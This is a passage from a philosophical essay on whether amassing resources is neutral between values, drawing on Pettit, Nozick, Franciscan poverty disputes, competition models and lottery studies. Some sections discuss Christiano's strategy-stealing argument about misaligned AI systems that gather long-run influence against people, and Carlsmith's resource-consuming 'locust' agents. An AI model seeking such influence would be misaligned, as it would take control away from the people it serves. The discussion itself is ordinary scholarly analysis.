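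Pettit's remedy is to put safeguards around power, which doesn't require anybody to stay poor. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Some people may own yachts or private planes while others don't, provided the law protects everyone's basic liberties and the inequalities don't grow large enough to make people dependent. The state that enforces the law must also answer to its citizens, or it will dominate them itself.

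In Pettit's example of power under control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. The council could accept similar limits by holding the valley under published rules that a court enforces and letting both towns vote on any use of the land. Philosophers disagree about whether reliable rules are enough to prevent domination or whether the people affected must have control themselves, but this arrangement would largely satisfy either side.

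These safeguards seem a good answer as long as the council's power is limited, though they make it somewhat less flexible. Bob isn't free to do what he likes with the keys, and a council that needs the neighbors' agreement has fewer options. The safeguards are a much weaker answer when one holder controls nearly everything, because a court can restrain a powerful party only if somebody else has the means to enforce its rulings. Tarsney's results also support the usefulness reply best in that case.

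Defenders can't easily dismiss non-domination as a value that few people share, either. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that Pettit uses non-domination to support a state that is neutral between citizens' conceptions of the good. On Pettit's account, people who agree about little else all have reason to want non-domination.

### Taking what someone else owns

So far the valley has been empty. Suppose instead that a family owns it and refuses to sell. The council seizes it, spends ten years deciding what to do with it, and then builds a hospital there that saves hundreds of lives. Many people would say the hospital did not justify the seizure.

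Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that rights are "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even that of protecting rights. An official whose goal is to protect rights might frame an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill many people. An official who treats rights as side constraints would refuse, even though more people's rights would be violated as a result.

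Under a constraint like this, the council acts wrongly when it takes the valley, and nothing it does with the land afterwards changes that. Nozick also thought that people's entitlement to what they hold depends on how they got it. The council would therefore have no good title to the valley, and could not gain one by using the land well. Even if it returned the land and tried to put things right, it would still have acted wrongly, so free disposal fails here too.

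The obvious way to avoid this problem is to acquire things by permissible means, such as buying from willing sellers or claiming what nobody owns. Nozick did not object to large fortunes built this way. For unowned things, he adapted a condition from John Locke, that a claim must not leave others worse off by taking away their freedom to use the thing. So nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and then charge whatever they like. A claim to one empty valley among many would probably meet this condition, but a claim to everything humanity could ever reach looks more like the water hole, at least if outsiders get nothing in return.

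Defenders of option preservation may reply that ordinary limits do not apply when the alternative is extinction. Nozick left open whether side constraints may give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". But this argument appeals to necessity, and does not depend on whether resources help almost any goal. It would justify taking only what the emergency required. Preventing a plague, for instance, might require control over some laboratories, but not ownership of the asteroid belt.

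Rainer Forst has suggested treating non-domination as a side constraint too. On that view, a holder could not excuse dominating some people by saying it protects more people from a worse master.

### Friars who refused to own anything

Some values rule out holding resources, however one gets them. The Franciscans, a religious order that Francis of Assisi founded in the early thirteenth century, lived under a rule that forbade them to take a house, a place or anything else as their own, or to accept coins, even through other people. They also renounced common property, unlike monks in older orders, who had no private property but whose monasteries could own a great deal.

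They still needed food, clothes, churches and books, so someone had to own these. Pope Nicholas III ruled in *Exiit qui seminat*, a decree of 14 August 1279, that the owner was usually the Roman Church. In the translation in the British Academy's *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty* (1996), Nicholas distinguishes ownership, possession, usufruct (the right to use a thing and take its profits), the right of use, and "simple use of fact". He wrote that everybody needs the last of these to stay alive but can do without the others. A friar could therefore eat bread or read a book without having any right to it.

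Nicholas noted that Pope Innocent IV had already arranged for the papacy to be the owner, though accounts of the dispute sometimes date that role from this decree. Innocent made the arrangement in 1245, so it had lasted more than 75 years when Pope John XXII ended most of it.

Under Nicholas's rules, a donor who gave money for the friars' needs still owned it and could take it back until somebody spent it. The friars could tell the donor's agent what they needed and urge the agent to be honest, but they could not manage the money or sue if it disappeared. They had to refuse a vineyard that someone left them to cultivate, but they could accept the bequest if the will directed a suitable person to sell the vineyard and spend the proceeds on their needs.

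A defender of option preservation might offer a similar arrangement to everyone who rejects wealth. A trustee would hold their share, so that they would own nothing but could still draw on it if they changed their minds. This reply has some force, because a vow of poverty binds only the person who takes it. Humanity could acquire whole galaxies without making any friar break his vow, as long as it did not make him an owner.

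That exception matters because giving everyone an equal share in a common reserve is an attractive way to prevent domination, but it would make the friars owners in common, which they had renounced. They would need a way to give up their share without losing the law's protection.

The trustee may also provide too much. Nicholas told the friars not to accept goods for hoarding, or "under the pretext of providing for the future". He made exceptions for needs that take time to meet, such as copying books or putting up buildings, but otherwise the friars were to live by work, gifts and begging. A large fund, kept in case they later wanted it, would give them the security they had chosen to live without. This would be true even if their names were not on the deeds, because they saw having no store to fall back on as part of being poor.

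Trustees can also change their minds. Early in 1322, John XXII lifted the penalties that Nicholas had set for anyone who reopened the question. He reasoned, in the British Academy translation, that a lawmaker may revoke rules, including those of his predecessors, when experience shows them to be harmful. On 8 December 1322, in *Ad conditorem canonum*, he gave up the papacy's ownership of the friars' goods. He argued that the arrangement had left the friars more preoccupied with material things than orders that owned property in common. It had also involved the papacy in repeated lawsuits over property from which, he thought, it got nothing.

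John also argued that nobody can separate use from ownership in things that people use up. Someone who eats a loaf leaves nothing for its supposed owner to own. He was still defending this argument in 1329 in his reply to a critic, which the British Academy also translates.

In January 1323 Bonagratia of Bergamo, the order's representative at the papal court, formally protested. John imprisoned him for nearly a year, but also issued a revised decree, under the original 1322 date, in which the papacy kept its ownership of churches, books and liturgical equipment. The papacy therefore gave up its title in the first version, but only part of it in the replacement. By John's reasoning, the friars still had to own their food and firewood, which was enough to undermine a vow to own nothing. On 12 November 1323 he issued a short decree, *Quum inter nonnullos*, which made it heretical to insist that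 Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, individually or in common, a claim on which the friars had based their way of life.

The friars had little chance of holding the pope to the old arrangement. Bonagratia had described property as, above all, the ability to defend a thing in court. The friars had renounced every such right, so they had none to use against a pope who no longer wanted to be the owner, and an enforceable claim on the papacy would have been a form of the property they had sworn to do without. A trustee for people like this faces the same problem. Beneficiaries who can compel the trustee to act hold a power they wanted to refuse, but otherwise they depend on the trustee's goodwill, like the slave with the kindly master.

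Some friars may not have minded being dependent. They had vowed obedience as well as poverty, and Nicholas told them to leave a borrowed house freely if its owner changed his mind. But they minded very much that their dependence also put the vow itself at risk.

A third party can sometimes solve the problem. In many countries a public official can take a dishonest charity to court, so the people it serves don't need legal rights of their own against it. The Franciscans had no such protection, because no court had authority over the pope. People who refused power in a world with a single dominant holder would be in much the same position. If there were several independent powers, those people could hope that one would make another keep its promises.

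### Paying for the damage

Even if gathering resources makes humanity enormously rich, it may not be easy to compensate everyone who loses by it. A farmer whose field lies in the path of the road can use the money to buy another, but money is a poor way to compensate the friars, because they refused to have it.

Compensation in kind is more likely to work. A preserver who loses two stretches of the valley might accept permanent protection for ten stretches elsewhere, and Elliot allows that restored places have some value, even if it is less than the original's. A friar might accept a guarantee that nobody would ever make him own anything. But each offer requires the holder to give up options by leaving something unused or some power unexercised.

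Being able to compensate people is also different from doing it. Before the council takes the valley, it may need the preserver's vote, which gives it a reason to promise her something. It no longer has that reason once it has the land and the wardens. Losers can rely on compensation only if they receive it in advance or if somebody can enforce the promise, and enforcement again depends on the holder not being too powerful.

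Nozick asked why we do not let people violate one another's rights whenever they pay full compensation. Part of his answer was that some acts would keep everyone in fear even if payment were certain. He also pointed out that full compensation only returns victims to where they were, and lets the violator keep all the gain. Suppose the valley is worth 10 to the family and 100 to the council. Full compensation after a seizure is 10, but in a free sale the family could have held out for any price up to 100. A policy of acquiring first and compensating later therefore takes away people's power to bargain or refuse, even when they are compensated in full.

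Defenders might answer that values like these are too rare to matter much, which is plausible for a vow of absolute poverty, and perhaps for the preserver who would rather risk the quarry than accept a road. It is much less plausible for the wish not to live at somebody's mercy, or for the belief that theft is wrong even in a good cause, which are probably among the most widely shared values. But neither of these is an objection to acquisition as such. A town that bought its land honestly, shared control of it and accepted the rulings of an independent court would satisfy most people who hold them. The common objections are to wrongful taking and unchecked control, and far fewer people object to holding anything at all.

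That group's small size also doesn't justify ignoring it. If only a few people want a place left alone or want to live without property, everyone else gives up very little by letting them do so, as Baum and Owe's calculation shows for the Milky Way. The same calculation doesn't help someone who wants the entire cosmos left untouched. No reserve could satisfy her, and the first use of anything outside it would permanently override her values.

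## Models of competition and values that need restraint

In the cases so far, people lost because somebody altered land, took property or held power over them. But anyone who gathers resources more slowly than their rivals will also have less say in what happens later, even if nobody harms them. This is a particular problem for people with restraint values, which require leaving things unused or refusing certain means.

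### Gathering now and differing later

An argument from AI safety suggests that most values can survive such a race. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and that AI systems with goals nobody intended control the other 1%. People can expect to keep about 99% of the long-run future if, for any strategy the AI might use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which suits people who don't yet know what they want.

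Christiano takes the rest of the argument from Jessica Taylor. People could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 players are equal, and the human groups can together expect 99% of the influence.

The term "strategy stealing" comes from the mathematics of games, where it means using an opponent's strategy yourself. In some symmetrical board games, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. The proof works only if an extra move never hurts, which is much like assuming free disposal. The proof fails for chess, where having to move can lose the game.

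Joe Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, illustrates this assumption with a utilitarian competing against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the end, when the utilitarian uses its resources for happiness and the machine uses its resources for paperclips. The farmer, the dam-builder and the hospital's patron could likewise gather land and money by the same methods and differ only in how they spent them. The competition would then favor none of them.

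This gives defenders of the usefulness reply a workable definition of neutrality of effect, under which a race is neutral if each value's share of influence ends up about where it started. But in a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai points out that people use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" both for the claim that a group can keep its share of influence and for the claim that keeping it leads to an acceptable outcome. For example, a preserver who built as many roads as her rivals might end up with half the influence but no wilderness left to protect.

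Wei Dai also worried that people might copy a strategy that used up things they later found they wanted, but withdrew the point. Christiano had described such copying as a stopgap that would last perhaps a thousand years and end before anyone used most of the universe's resources. That is reassuring for people who care mainly about distant galaxies, but people who value undeveloped land on Earth could lose all of it in that time.

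### One percentage point a year

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One group's wealth grows by 3% a year, and the other's grows by 2% because it refuses some profitable methods, such as clearing old forest or forcing people to work.

| Years | Restrained group's wealth | Rival's wealth | Restrained group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19 | 27% |
| 200 | 52 | 369 | 12% |
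| 300 | 380 | 7,100 | 5% |

The restrained group still ends up 380 times richer than it began, so its members may be content if they only want to live by their own rules on their own land. But its falling share matters when the two groups compete for something in fixed supply. If both bid for the last unclaimed valley after 300 years, the rival will have nearly 19 times as much to spend.

The result depends on the gap lasting for centuries, and it may not last that long. If someone invents a cheap substitute for timber, refusing to clear forests may be only a slight disadvantage. Even a lasting gap, if it were only a tenth of a percentage point, would leave the restrained group with 43% after 300 years. Some scruples may even be an advantage, since people work better when nobody is threatening them. But Carlsmith warns against relying on this, because liberal societies have done well for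 only about a hundred years, and some harsher political system that nobody has tried may be more competitive.

Whether the restrained group can grow as fast as its rival now and practice restraint later depends on what its members object to. If they only want as much land as possible to lie unused in the end, they can grow by 3% a year for three centuries, keep half of everything, and then leave it alone. But if they object to clearing old forest or forcing people to work, they can't follow this plan, because the extra growth comes from doing those things.

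A temporary lapse wouldn't help much either. If the group used its rival's methods for the first hundred years and then gave them up, it would have about 12% after 300 years instead of 5%. The argument that justified using those methods for the first century would also justify using them for a second.

Christiano touches on this difficulty in reply to comments, where he imagines someone telling an AI system to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". This is close to a one-line statement of option preservation. He adds that the system should avoid downsides the user would consider serious. For many users this is a minor condition, but it may stop a restrained user's system from doing much of what rivals are doing.

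### Other advantages that rivals can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and a commenter sorted most of them into groups. Some goals make influence easier to gather. Some players can gain by threatening or destroying things, so they aren't competing for a prize of fixed size. People also care about things besides long-run influence, as the restrained group does.

Christiano illustrates the last of these with spending. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources devotes all of them to long-run influence, while people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. He expects this to be a one-time advantage, and thinks a majority could recover the lost influence by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this too glib, because even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Slower growth is worse, since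 the loss compounds every year.

A tax could offset this disadvantage, though. In the growth example, the rival could keep the two groups equal by giving about half a percent of its wealth to the restrained group each year. But the restrained group would then live partly on the proceeds of what it refuses to do. Some opponents of logging would accept a share of the timber money to protect other forests, but others would think that taking it made them complicit in the logging.

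Restraint can also be a disadvantage in building institutions. Christiano suspects that effective institutions are easier to build around some values than others, and that big groups may do best when they pursue things like short-term measures of success. A trust that leaves trees standing can't track monthly sales the way a timber company can. People with rare values also can't copy a majority's strategy of working mainly with people who share its values.

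Some of the asymmetries may favor restraint. Christiano thinks that simple values may be easier to coordinate around and to persuade people of, and "never build here" is simpler than most plans for building. A member of Carlsmith's audience made a similar point, that it is often hard to say whether good or bad values would gain when the assumption fails. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick the rival that good values would do worst against. A real rival might have scruples too. But in a race among many groups, those least held back by scruples tend to grow fastest, so their share of the total rises even if they start out rare.

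### When both sides can lose

In Taylor's argument, influence over the future is a prize of fixed size, so whatever one side gains, another loses. Wei Dai objects that in real contests, including technological races, the players can destroy some or all of the prize. A player who minds the destruction less then has an advantage that the others can't copy.

Wei Dai illustrates this with a game in which at most one of two players can win. The cautious player scores 3 if she wins, 2 if her rival wins and 0 if both lose. Her rival scores 3 if he wins and 0 otherwise. She moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both lose. If she passes, he has the same three choices, but the button gives him the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, a coin toss decides the winner.

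If the rival gets his turn, he will press the button, because that gives him an expected score of 1.8, compared with 1.5 from the coin toss. The cautious player can foresee this. She expects 1.8 if she presses the button first, 1.2 if she passes and 2 if she surrenders, so she surrenders. Nobody presses the button, and the rival wins everything. Both players had the same moves, but she loses because she would rather see him win than risk ruining them both.

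An agreement that both will pass would raise her expected score to 2.5. But her rival would get only 1.5 from it, while he gets 3 if she surrenders, so he has no reason to sign. A preserver who would rather give up the valley than see it burn is in a similar position if her opponent doesn't mind a fire.

Some people reply that the long-run contest is close to zero-sum for those who care mainly about distant resources, since little that anyone does today will change how many stars there are. They consider the strategy-stealing assumption a good starting point, with exceptions worth listing one by one. Christiano similarly says that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but thinks it is close enough to be a working approximation. That may be reasonable for estimating how much of the future people will control in total. But the approximation leaves out refusals and risks, the main concerns of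 restraint values, so it is much less reliable for judging whether the race is fair to them.

### The race to the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) presents an economic model of extreme competition among colonists spreading from star to star. Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each one goes to whoever lands first. A colony grows on its star's resources and then launches "seeds" toward other systems. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or change enough, and that the process lasts long enough, for selection to determine behavior at the frontier.

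Suppose one colony launches sturdy seeds, and ten survive to found new colonies. Its neighbor spends the same resources on faster seeds, and only one survives, but it reaches the next unclaimed system first. As long as colonies at the front leave more than one successor on average, some can pull ahead by giving up successors for speed. This stops only when colonies at the front average one successor each, because they then have no surplus left to trade for speed.

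Hanson concludes that these colonists will "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". A colony that stopped to protect a valley or to reflect on its values would fall behind. People who want to settle their values before acting are therefore also restrained competitors. Carlsmith likewise lists a lack of reflection or caution among a rival's possible advantages.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, since the colonists ignore resources that grow too slowly to be worth their time. A preserver might take some comfort in this, but nobody has decided to protect those resources, and Hanson notes that slower waves of colonists with different preferences might follow.

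Selection may be weaker than the model implies. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations. If settlers could travel long distances directly, selection would have few generations to act on, though competition within a civilization might still change its strategy. Hanson also doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume. That fraction could be small, because near the speed of light even much more energy adds very little speed.

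If so, a civilization that wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people could expand at almost full speed and turn to that goal once there was nothing left to claim. Even a preserver might do quite well by using one star in a million to claim and defend a galaxy and leaving the rest wild. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space favors defenders at about 80%, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort. This would help a preserver who was willing to stake claims, but it would make matters worse for one who objected to claiming anything, because her rivals' claims would be nearly impossible to undo.

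Wei Dai has sketched a much smaller version of the race. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they have. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. When each responds as well as it can to the other, both burn a quarter of a galaxy and end up with three-quarters. If they had burned nothing and split the second galaxy evenly, each would have had a whole galaxy.

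Suppose one of them refuses to burn anything. The other can then take the whole second galaxy by burning almost nothing, and ends up with nearly one and a half galaxies while the refuser has half of one. Refusing saves a lot of resources, but only the rival benefits.

Carlsmith thinks discussions of such races often confuse two problems. In the first, competition leaves all the players worse off than some alternative, as when two countries pile up weapons that neither wants, so everyone has a reason to coordinate. In the second, some rivals don't want to stop. His example is a "locust", an agent whose end goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and which therefore gains nothing from an agreement to slow down.

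The obvious remedy is to prevent or limit the competition, for example by banning the creation of such agents or restricting space settlement and military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of such prevention, at least against locusts. So protecting restraint may require someone strong enough to hold everyone else back, and many people would consider living under such a power harmful in itself.

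### Leaving it to the rivals

Defenders of option preservation can point out that refusing to compete isn't neutral either. If the restrained group keeps to its rules for 300 years, its rival will make most of the decisions about whatever is left to divide, and the group knew this when it chose to hold back. Critics say the council prejudges the valley's future by claiming it, but they should admit that letting the neighbors have it would also prejudge its future.

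This reply is persuasive for people who want wild places to exist and don't mind what they have to do to save them. Suppose two groups end up dividing 100 stretches of wild land in proportion to their wealth. If the group that wants to preserve the land holds back, it saves about 5. If it grows as fast as its rival, it controls 50 but has to develop some of them to keep up. It saves more by competing as long as it develops fewer than 45. Holding back would save as much only in a race as fierce as Hanson's, where keeping up requires using up nearly everything.

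The reply doesn't apply to people for whom refusing to force others to work is a side constraint, in Nozick's sense. They can accept that refusing will reduce their influence and still refuse.

The reply doesn't make accumulation neutral either, since it shows only that both policies bias the outcome. It also matters who started the race. A council that joins a race that has already begun isn't to blame for the pressure on its more scrupulous members. But if its claim to the valley makes the neighboring town start claiming land too, the council has helped create the race it uses as an excuse.

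Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, instead of copying it or giving way to it. Most countries eventually banned slavery despite its profits, which removed the advantage as well as the practice. A ban can help restraint values that most people share, or at least tolerate, but it does little for a lone preserver or a small order of friars.

### Paying rivals to hold back

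A minority that can't outlaw something may still be able to buy protection from it. In an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse describe a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. People can trade for moral reasons in the same way, for instance by buying a plot of Amazon land to save it from logging.

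MacAskill and Moorhouse expect enormous gains from such trades in the future, because groups will still want different things in different places. Some may want to preserve particularly beautiful regions of the cosmos, while others want rocky planets to live on. Advanced AI might also remove many of the obstacles. It could make unbreakable contracts, and many AI delegates could search for bargains that people would never notice.

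Restraint values seem well suited to this kind of trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship have little to offer each other, while either could bargain well with someone who cares mainly about the environment. If the restrained group wants to protect a few forests and its rival would be just as happy with other land, even a 5% share of wealth may be enough for the group to protect those forests.

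Trade works less well when the rival wants every resource it can get and values each additional one as much as the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such views will gain much from trading with one another, unless the same resources can serve both. A reserve can't serve both sides if one wants to use everything in it. The restrained group must then compensate the rival in full for each forest it protects, so it can protect only as much as its resources allow.

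Some values that call for restraint also rule out paying others for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that someone might think carbon offsets improve the world and still think it wrong to buy them. Similarly, an opponent of forced labor might refuse to pay the people who practice it to stop, or might refuse to have money at all, like the Franciscans. A binding agreement, in which all sides accept the same limits and nobody pays, would suit her better. But a rival that profits from forced labor has little reason to sign such an agreement without getting something in return.

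### Threats

Agents who can make credible deals can also make credible threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Christiano gives a starker example, in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't do the same, because they have more to lose. Restrained groups are likely to face the same asymmetry. They may refuse to make threats themselves, and what they want to protect is often easy to damage, as when one person burns down a forest that took centuries to grow.

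Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous harm. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, threats that are carried out take up 1% of all resources. If bad things count for as much as good ones, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, because 1% of resources produces harm instead of good. If bad things count for 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good the other 99% could produce. People who won't make threats could also lose most of their resources to people who will, even if nobody ever carries one out.

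An absolute refusal to do something oneself offers some protection against extortion. Alice can extort Bob because he wants less cruelty in the world, whoever commits it. If his only rule were never to mistreat an animal himself, he would have no reason to give in to her threat. People who want to protect something in the world are therefore the most exposed to threats, and they also have the most to gain from trade.

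Laws against extortion help today, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. Threats are also hard to distinguish from ordinary refusals to cooperate. They admit they have not looked into the problem in much depth, and that there is very little public writing about it, partly because discussing threats may encourage them. Their optimism about trade depends heavily on someone solving this problem.

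### When to make the bargain

If the two groups in the growth example agreed today to divide the unclaimed valleys in proportion to their wealth, the restrained group would get half. If they agreed in a hundred years, it would get 27%, and in three hundred years, 5%. The restrained group therefore has a strong reason to bargain early. People who follow option preservation leave ultimate questions until later, but a restrained group that does this loses bargaining power for as long as it waits.

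MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine early bargains, in which people trade claims and options on distant resources before anyone has settled much of space. They note that the same procedure can produce very different results at different times. People of ordinary means may be satisfied with a modest share, but once they are very rich they may want every additional resource as much as the last. And because nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, people may be more willing to accept a fair process now than they will be once they know whether it favors them.

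Early bargains have a drawback for people who want to keep their options open, because a promise that nobody can break is itself an irreversible decision. The parties could reduce this drawback by agreeing now to protect certain places and ban certain methods for a fixed period, and to lift the protection only if the restrained group consents. That group's veto would be as strong after 300 years as on the day of signing, however small its share of the wealth had become, provided that someone could still make the richer group honor it.

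## Studies of how wealth and power change people's values

A group that postpones its final choices has to trust whoever will make them. By then those people will have spent years gathering resources, and premise 4 of the usefulness reply is that this will not distort their choices.

Rich people tend to be somewhat less supportive of redistribution than poor people and somewhat more likely to vote for right-wing parties. But this doesn't show that wealth changed their views, since people who care a lot about money may work harder to get it, and children of rich parents often inherit property and also pick up their parents' opinions. The most useful evidence comes from cases where people gained wealth by chance, or where researchers handed it out at random.

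### Money from a lottery

Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, surveyed people who had played Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011. The questionnaire, sent in 2016, did not mention lotteries, and 3,362 people (69%) answered it. The researchers compared winners of large prizes with people who had won less under the same rules, or with similar players who had bought as many tickets and won nothing. Within each group, only luck determined how much each person won.

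Winners' support for taxes on capital fell by 0.044 standard deviations for each $100,000 won (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). These were taxes on wealth, inheritance and real estate, which Sweden had abolished a decade earlier and might have brought back. Under the old wealth tax, someone who had won $100,000 would have owed up to $803 a year.

Little else clearly changed. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero both for attitudes to redistribution and for a set of seven questions about whether various kinds of behavior are morally defensible. Winners placed themselves slightly further to the right, but chance could explain the difference. Support for the mainstream right-wing parties rose by about 1.5 percentage points per $100,000 won, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They acknowledge that winners may have shifted to the right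 on many questions by amounts too small for the survey to detect.

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) had found similar results in the United States. They interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern state between 1983 and 2000, and compared winners of different amounts. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views about inequality and the role of government hardly differed.

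*Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) found a larger effect among British lottery winners. It used an annual survey of the same people to compare each winner's views after a bigger win with their views after a smaller one. The evidence comes mainly from 541 wins of £500 or more. Such a win moved people about 0.13 points towards the Conservatives on a seven-point scale from strong Labour support to strong Conservative support. The effect appeared mostly among men.

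That is a large political shift for a few hundred pounds, and Brännlund and colleagues calculate that the British estimate is orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary political difference between richer and poorer people. Powdthavee and Oswald also didn't know how many tickets people had bought, so people who started gambling more while moving to the right for other reasons could have affected the result. The study by Brännlund and colleagues deserves more weight, because it had larger prizes and a better comparison group.

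Regular payments don't seem to change people's politics much either. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* describes an experiment in which a non-profit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments left political preferences largely unchanged, though there was some evidence that they led people to see work as more important.

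So unearned wealth seems to leave most of a person's outlook unchanged, and to that extent these studies support premise 4. But winners did change their minds about taxes on the things they now owned. For a council that has claimed a valley, the nearest equivalent is the question of whether to give it up. If holding something makes people less willing to part with it, the free disposal in premise 2 is little help, because they may keep it even when their original values favored giving it up.

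The Swedish results also suggest that the change may not last once the money is spent. More recent winners tended to be more hostile to capital taxes, with an estimated effect of 0.108 standard deviations per $100,000 for someone who had only just won. About a fifth of a typical prize still appeared in official wealth records ten years later. The trend could be due to chance, but it fits the simple idea that people's views on these taxes follow their current wealth. If they do, a holder who gave up the resources would return to its old opinion. This is of limited comfort, because the holder would have to decide whether to give them up while its opinion was still changed by having them.

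### A title to a plot of land

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought it belonged to the state, but it was made up of thirteen tracts with different private owners. Three years later the province passed a law to buy the owners out and give the squatters legal titles. Eight owners accepted the money, but five went to court. Most of those cases were still unresolved two decades later, so the families on the disputed tracts had no titles. When the families chose their plots, they could not have known which owners would sue.

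*Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared 191 households that had land titles with 122 that did not. All the households had arrived before the landowners made their decisions. The study also used the same questions to survey 546 residents of greater Buenos Aires.

| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
|---|---|---|---|
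| A person can succeed without a large supportive group | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| People who work hard do better than those who don't | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |
| Other people can be trusted | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |

The titles made no clear difference to beliefs about hard work, and the evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on success and money. Still, squatters with titles held beliefs much closer to those of the city at large, although they were poor and lived beside neighbors without titles. The published version of the study, *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), reports that titled squatters scored 20% higher than untitled ones on an index of these pro-market beliefs.

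They also asked people what they thought was right, not just what they thought was true. One question was whether it is fair to pay a fast, punctual bricklayer more than a slower one who has a larger family to support. Another was whether a family may occupy land that its owner isn't using, as all of them had once done. The two groups gave similar answers, but with samples this small, the survey could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points on any one question.

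People use their beliefs when they choose among values, so this result matters for premise 4 even though only beliefs seem to have changed. For example, Kis's individualist and communalist disagree partly about how much people need the groups they were born into. Someone who comes to believe that anybody can succeed alone may well choose the individualist society without any change in their values.

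Brännlund and colleagues asked Swedish lottery winners similar questions about trust, money and succeeding without a group, and found no effect of winning on their answers. The winners already had secure property, whereas the squatters gained a new legal status and no longer faced eviction. Security rather than wealth may therefore have changed the squatters' beliefs.

### Fifty pounds in the stock market

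Both groups did little to get what they received by chance. The council would spend years building, taxing and guarding, and premise 4 is about the effect of acquiring things as well as having them. Two experiments come closer to testing the effect of acquiring things, because their participants were asked to trade.

For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) recruited about 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never owned shares. They gave 1,560 of them £50 to invest over six weeks. Some traded real company shares with real money. Others traded with pretend money, or traded assets whose value depended on the results of American sports teams.

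The people who traded real shares for real money moved to the right on economic fairness, inequality and the role of luck. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* puts the shift at 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. These traders also became 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting citizens invest their national insurance savings in the stock market, but their views on unemployment assistance did not change. Across all the groups that traded, the shift in values largely persisted a year later.

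The sum was too small for a change in wealth to explain this, and it made little difference whether people's investments had done well. The shift was smaller among those who traded sports assets, and the researchers could not detect one among those who used pretend money. So trading itself seems to have caused the shift, at least when people had something at stake in real companies. The contrast with sports assets is only suggestive, since a result that falls short of statistical significance may still reflect a real effect.

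In an earlier experiment in Israel, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave people Israeli or Palestinian stocks to trade. According to The Monkey Cage's *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations, let them trade stocks* (2018), the traders were about five percentage points less likely than a control group to vote for the hawkish Likud party and four to six points more likely to vote for parties that wanted to restart the peace process. The results differed little between people given Israeli stocks and people given Palestinian ones.

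These results are stronger evidence against premise 4 than the lottery studies are. Six weeks of trading with £50 changed economic opinions that a large lottery prize barely affected. The studies took place in different countries and used different questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a policy of gathering resources could influence people through the daily activities it involves, even if it never made them rich.

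### Whether earning changes people more than winning

The ideal experiment would have some people earn a fortune and give others the same fortune by luck. Nobody has run it, and it is probably infeasible, but the Swedish data allow a rough comparison.

Among players who had won little or nothing, those with higher household incomes were less supportive of redistribution and more inclined to think that success comes from hard work. Brännlund and colleagues converted the lottery prizes into an equivalent yearly income and found neither pattern among the winners. If anything, large prizes made people believe slightly less in hard work. The difference between the two sets of results is too large to be due to chance.

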